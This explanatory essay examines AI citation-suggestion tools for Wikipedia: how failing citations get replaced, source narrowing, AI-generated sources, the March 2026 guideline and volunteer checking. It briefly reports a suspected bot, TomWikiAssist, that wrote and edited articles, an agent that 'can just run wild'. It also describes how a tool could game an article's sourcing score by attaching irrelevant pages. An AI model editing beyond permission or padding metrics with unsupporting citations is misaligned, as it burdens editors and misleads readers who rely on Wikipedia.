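The risk is greater than the overall number of false claims would suggest, because false claims are more likely to have failing citations in the first place. Take 1,000 claims, of which 30 are false. Suppose the citation fails for 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. That gives 24 false claims and 194 true ones with failing citations, so 11% of the claims that need a new source are false, compared with 3% of all claims. (All these numbers are invented.)

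The search itself then removes some of the danger, since false statements are usually harder to find support for. Suppose the tool finds a supporting page for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones:

| Claims with failing citations (invented example) | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 194 | 24 | 11% |
| Tool finds a supporting page | 116 | 5 | 4% |
| Tool finds nothing | 78 | 19 | 20% |

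The five false claims in the middle row are now harder to spot, because each has lost a failing citation that might have led an editor to question it and gained one that passes inspection. The claims in the bottom row deserve the most attention, so a tool that prominently reported "no good source found" could improve accuracy more than one that always displayed its best candidate.

The example assumes that false claims are hard to support, but Wikipedia's popularity weakens that assumption because other websites copy its articles. A copy that repeats an error word for word will match the claim better than an independent source that states the correct fact in different words. An editor who cites the copy is then using Wikipedia's own error to support the claim.

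There seems to be no documented case of a citation tool giving a false Wikipedia claim a convincing source. This is only slightly reassuring, because people probably wouldn't notice such a case. Editors can reduce the risk by searching for evidence against a claim as well as for it. A general-purpose model with web search can help with this, but SIDE could not.

### A narrower range of sources

A tool can suggest only sources it can search, and free web pages are the easiest to search. Wunsch said that chatbots favour them over authoritative books and scholarship behind paywalls. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' study, AI tools found about two to five times as many articles with a university library login as without one.

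Each replacement may look harmless by itself. Suppose an article on a town in Senegal cites a French thesis from the 1970s, and a tool suggests an English tourism site that gives the same founding date. The new citation supports the claim and is easier for most readers to check. But if editors make the same swap throughout the article, the thesis disappears. The next person to expand the article will start from the tourism site and may never learn that the thesis exists.

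Wikipedia's essay on responsibly using large language models warns that a model may not recommend the best sources, which can introduce bias, and that editors may still have to read widely to represent all the significant views on a subject. It also notes that models can find sources in other languages. An editor who can't read French might never have found the thesis without a model. Whether a tool narrows or widens the range of sources probably depends on its index and on what the editor asks for.

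Evidence from AI search engines is inconclusive. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites. The 25 most popular sites, 0.3% of the total, received 23.8% of the citations. But more than half of the other sites received just one citation each, so the systems also used many obscure sources.

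Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of the citations. Wikipedia doesn't accept its own articles as sources, so a tool for its editors would have to exclude them. Government sites received a third of the citations to the top 25 sites, which included few news outlets.

Allaham and Diakopoulos used only English questions and removed any that weren't relevant to the United States, so their results can't show a bias towards English. They also didn't ask people to find sources for the same questions. Human editors have favourite websites too, and nobody seems to have compared their choices directly with those of AI. For now, the evidence of narrowing consists mainly of tests of access and the impressions of people who read a lot of AI-assisted work.

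### Sources that a machine wrote

Verifiability depends on somebody checking a fact before publishing it. If a language model wrote the source and nobody reviewed it, the citation shows only that a model produced the same statement. The model may have learned that statement from Wikipedia.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested how often AI search engines cite AI-generated pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 of the cited pages and ran it through Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education also uses. Pangram classified 3,056 of the pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7.3%.

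The researchers call the 16% a lower bound because Pangram misses some machine-written text. They tested it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Assuming a machine wrote all 105, Pangram missed 33 of them, or 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

False alarms could instead make the figure too high, but probably not by much. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022. With a sample of that size, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 pages. But those texts are older than ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show how Pangram would classify drafts that people write themselves and then have a model polish, as many now do. The researchers looked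 for a statement about AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so they couldn't confirm Pangram's results that way.

A machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong. Some of the flagged pages were on government sites, including PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, where authors may have used a model to improve their English. An editor can still judge such a paper by its journal and authors. A page with no identifiable author is a more serious problem.

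The flagged pages came from 1,754 websites, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page. Blocking the 35 sites with the most flagged pages would cover only about a quarter of the total. One of those 35, factually.co, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says it isn't perfect.

Such pages have also reached Wikipedia. In November 2026 the French technology news site Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, announced that they would work together to remove them. Next had compiled a database of about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considered largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service, reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of these sites.

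These figures don't show how the references were added. Editors can find such sites with an ordinary search engine, and site owners may add links for publicity, so the 30,000 references can't be treated as suggestions from a citation tool. Some may also date from before a site began to publish machine-written text. But a tool that searches the open web will find the same sites, and it may rate them highly if they state facts plainly in short articles.

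Volunteers are spending December 2026 removing references to 31 of the 2,187 sites, one for each day of the month. That is 1.4% of the sites, though it could be a larger share of the references if the volunteers chose the most-cited ones. The partners also want to block such sources from being added. This would help with suggested citations too, since a tool's developers could exclude everything on the same list.

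### How common the damage is

Most of the available figures are about AI-written text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to create about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. Some of the AI-assisted articles promoted businesses or political interests, while in others people had probably used AI only to help with the writing. The estimate is more than two years old. Models have since become much better and more popular, but Wikipedia has made its rules stricter, so the current share could be higher or lower.

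Wiki Education's staff were already checking that the sources new editors cited existed. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organisation's review of 2025, describes how two of its experts, Brianda Felix and Ian Ramjohn, found more and more text that looked machine-written in the first half of that year. Typical signs included bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. When staff checked 178 articles that Pangram had flagged, more than two-thirds failed verification.

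The detector appears to have been reliable in this setting. Ross said that when Wiki Education ran years of old student work through Pangram, it flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. But a flag doesn't always mean the student used AI. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the panel that some flags on her students' work had come from AI-generated text already in the articles they were editing.

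Nobody has comparable figures for suggested citations added to human text. Detectors analyse writing style, and a citation has almost none. If an editor writes a sentence, asks a chatbot for a source and adds the link by hand, the edit looks the same as if they had found the source in a library catalogue. Since September 2026, an automatic filter on English Wikipedia has logged edits with possible AI-sourced citations, presumably by looking for traces that chatbots leave in web addresses. It can't catch a source that an editor has typed in.

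The closest thing to an experiment is a small randomised trial by Corrale de Matos and colleagues. Bayer's *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* summarises it for The Signpost. Thirty-six audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia, half of them with help from ChatGPT. Twenty experts then scored 30 of the texts without knowing which students had used it. The ChatGPT group's language improved by 0.68 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.28 for the other group.

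Their references scored slightly worse, but the difference wasn't significant, with a reported p-value of 0.859. Such a high value for a drop of 0.27 suggests a one-tailed test for improvement only. A two-tailed test, which also covers harm, would have given about 0.28, still far from significance. With 15 texts per group, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. The experts also rated how fully the students had cited their text and how reliable the sources were, but those ratings don't show whether each source supported its sentence. A text about a beetle might have scored quite well even if it cited a reliable paper on crabs.

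There is good evidence that AI-written articles often have bad citations, but hardly any on whether suggested citations make human-written articles better or worse. Judging the suggestion tools by the first finding would be unfair, because an editor who wrote a claim knows what it is supposed to mean and usually had some source in mind. But the lack of documented damage isn't evidence that the tools are safe, because such damage is hard to see.

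### What the March 2026 guideline bans and permits

English Wikipedia's first guideline on AI-written articles said only that editors shouldn't use large language models to generate new articles from scratch (November 2025 version, quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors could still add AI-written paragraphs to existing articles, as somebody had done with the beetle.

On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a stricter version of the rules on AI-generated content, proposed by Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the cleanup project. By then they were "being overwhelmed" by administrative reports about language models, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and an overwhelming majority supported the proposal. Earlier that month, a suspected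 bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than any human editor.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use a model to generate or rewrite article content. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. They must review the suggestions before using any, and the model may not add content of its own. Within a week, editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", as the text quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) shows.
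- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow a separate guideline.

According to the guideline, even copyediting calls for caution because a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it. The same problem occurs when a later editor changes a death toll but leaves the old citation in place.

The guideline doesn't mention asking a model to find sources. The ban doesn't seem to apply to an editor who does so, reads the source and adds the citation by hand, because the editor hasn't used the model to write anything. The essay on responsible use also treats finding sources as a legitimate purpose. It advises editors to read the sources and write the content themselves, and to ignore the model's summary. Wikipedia essays are only advice, but the verifiability policy makes whoever adds material responsible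 for showing that a source supports it, even if a model suggested the source.

Translators have similar duties. They must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and they should check the original article's sources, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation lets them keep a raw translation in a draft while they work on it, but they must immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. If translators don't check the sources, they could copy a bad citation into the English article, and few English readers would be able to spot it.

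The ban could encourage developers to build citation tools that always look for a new source, even when rewriting a few words would be better. Sometimes the right response to a weak citation is to change the claim. In the lighthouse example, an editor could keep the book and remove the exact year. A tool may tell the editor this, but if the editor pastes in the tool's new wording, that is AI-written content. Suggesting another source doesn't raise this problem. In practice, an editor can easily make such a small change by hand.

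Editors have also made it quicker to remove AI-written text. Under Wikipedia's process for presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once a user has an established history of AI use, other editors may revert a series of that user's edits without reviewing each one. If the user is the only significant contributor to a page, other editors may propose deleting the whole page. This must remove some sound citations along with the bad ones. The cleanup project advises editors to be careful not to delete legitimate sources when removing bad AI text.

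The case for accepting that loss is that writing with a model takes seconds and checking takes much longer. Wikipedia's essay on large language models refers to an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Likewise, someone who accepts 50 suggested citations in an afternoon without reading them leaves days of work for other people.

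Accuracy isn't the only motive for the ban. A headline in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the ban's purpose as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that Wikipedians care that people write their content, though he added that the guideline still treats language models as having some use. People who hold this view would object to an AI-written sentence even if it were correct and well sourced. They have less reason to object to a machine that helps an editor find a history book that a person wrote.

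### The case for letting machines help

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia and sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, also distinguishes between AI that edits and AI that assists editors. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia wouldn't let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough". He said that newer models invent things less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he thought AI agents could help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

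An alert of that kind is similar to a suggested citation because the machine finds a source that an editor didn't know about, and the editor decides what to do with it. Wales's complaint about invention applies less to a tool that points to an existing page, though such a page doesn't help if it lacks the fact.

The main argument for assistance is the shortage of volunteers. More than half a million English articles have a "citation needed" tag, and that doesn't count citations that fail without anyone noticing. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, say that Wikipedia's upkeep requires much more time than volunteers have available. Experienced editors spend much of their time on administration and quality control, and more than half of articles never improve after they are created.

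Wikipedia has relied on automation for most of its history. Bots make as many as 16.5% of the edits to the English edition, mostly to fix mistakes, add links and do other tedious jobs. Reeves and Simperl cite interviews in which editors said they would accept machine-learning systems as long as people kept overall control and could see how the systems reached their results. A citation tool that shows its evidence and leaves the decision to an editor meets both conditions better than one that edits articles by itself.

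The Wikimedia Foundation already runs one system that addresses part of the backlog. Baigutanova and colleagues built it to estimate what share of the sentences that need a citation don't have one. It reads every uncited sentence in an article, together with its neighbours and the section title, and predicts whether Wikipedia's editors would want a source for it. The article's score is

RN = u / (c + u),

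where u is the number of uncited sentences that the model thinks need a citation and c is the number of sentences that already have one. An article with 30 cited sentences and 10 that need a citation scores 10 / 40, or 25%. Lower is better.

The system neither suggests sources nor checks existing ones. Baigutanova and colleagues treat human editors' citations as the gold standard and don't run the model on sentences that already have them, partly to save time. An article in which every sentence cites an irrelevant paper would therefore score 0%, the best possible result.

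This would matter if people used the score as a target. An editor or a poorly designed tool could raise it by attaching almost any page to the ten uncited sentences. The article would look better sourced but be no easier to verify, and citations that fail verification are harder to find than missing ones. The system is meant primarily to help outside organisations that reuse Wikipedia's content judge how well sourced an article is, and a score raised this way could easily mislead them.

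Some of these limits come from the need for speed. Wikipedia receives about six edits a second, or half a million a day, and the Foundation wants a result within half a second without using graphics processors. A small language model can process a few sentences in that time. Fetching a web page, finding the right passage and comparing it with the claim takes longer, and many websites block the request.

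### How volunteers check sources now

Volunteers do most of the checking. In an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026, Lebleu said that the cleanup project no longer looks only for stock phrases. Its members also examine editing histories and whether citations support their claims, as 林 reports. This makes sense now that models produce fewer obvious giveaways. Checking citations can reveal an irrelevant source even when a person has learned to avoid the phrases on a list of AI habits.

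The project's guide recommends starting with a suspicious sentence and comparing it with its source. If the source doesn't support it, volunteers look at the same editor's other recent contributions, and they can use a tool called WikiBlame to find who added a particular passage. They are supposed to talk to the editor before assuming the worst. Cases too big for one person go to a public noticeboard. A high score from a detector doesn't by itself justify fast deletion, because human writing sometimes resembles machine-generated text.

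Software increasingly helps with the first step. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot, and other language editions added the warning in October. The warning catches careless copying, but people can avoid it by retyping the text, and it doesn't check whether the text is true or supported by its sources.

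Volunteers have also built tools that compare a claim with its source. Lebleu mentioned one in the interview and said it still makes mistakes. The best published error rates are still those for Alaexis's script, which catches about 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good citations. In ordinary articles, as few as one in five of its warnings would be right.

The same tool should work much better on the text that the cleanup project checks. If 50 out of 100 citations in a suspicious article fail, the tool would flag 35 of those 50 and at most about 8 of the 50 good ones, so more than 80% of its warnings would be right. This assumes that its error rates stay the same, but citations that a model chose because they look relevant may be harder to judge than a link to a front page.

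Editors could use such a tool to screen suggested citations before accepting them. If 40 of 100 suggestions were bad, it would catch 28 of those and reject up to 9 of the 60 good ones, leaving 51 good suggestions and 12 bad ones. The share of bad suggestions would fall from 40% to 19%. The improvement would be smaller if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they rely on similar language models. An editor would still have to read all 63 remaining suggestions to find the 12 bad ones.
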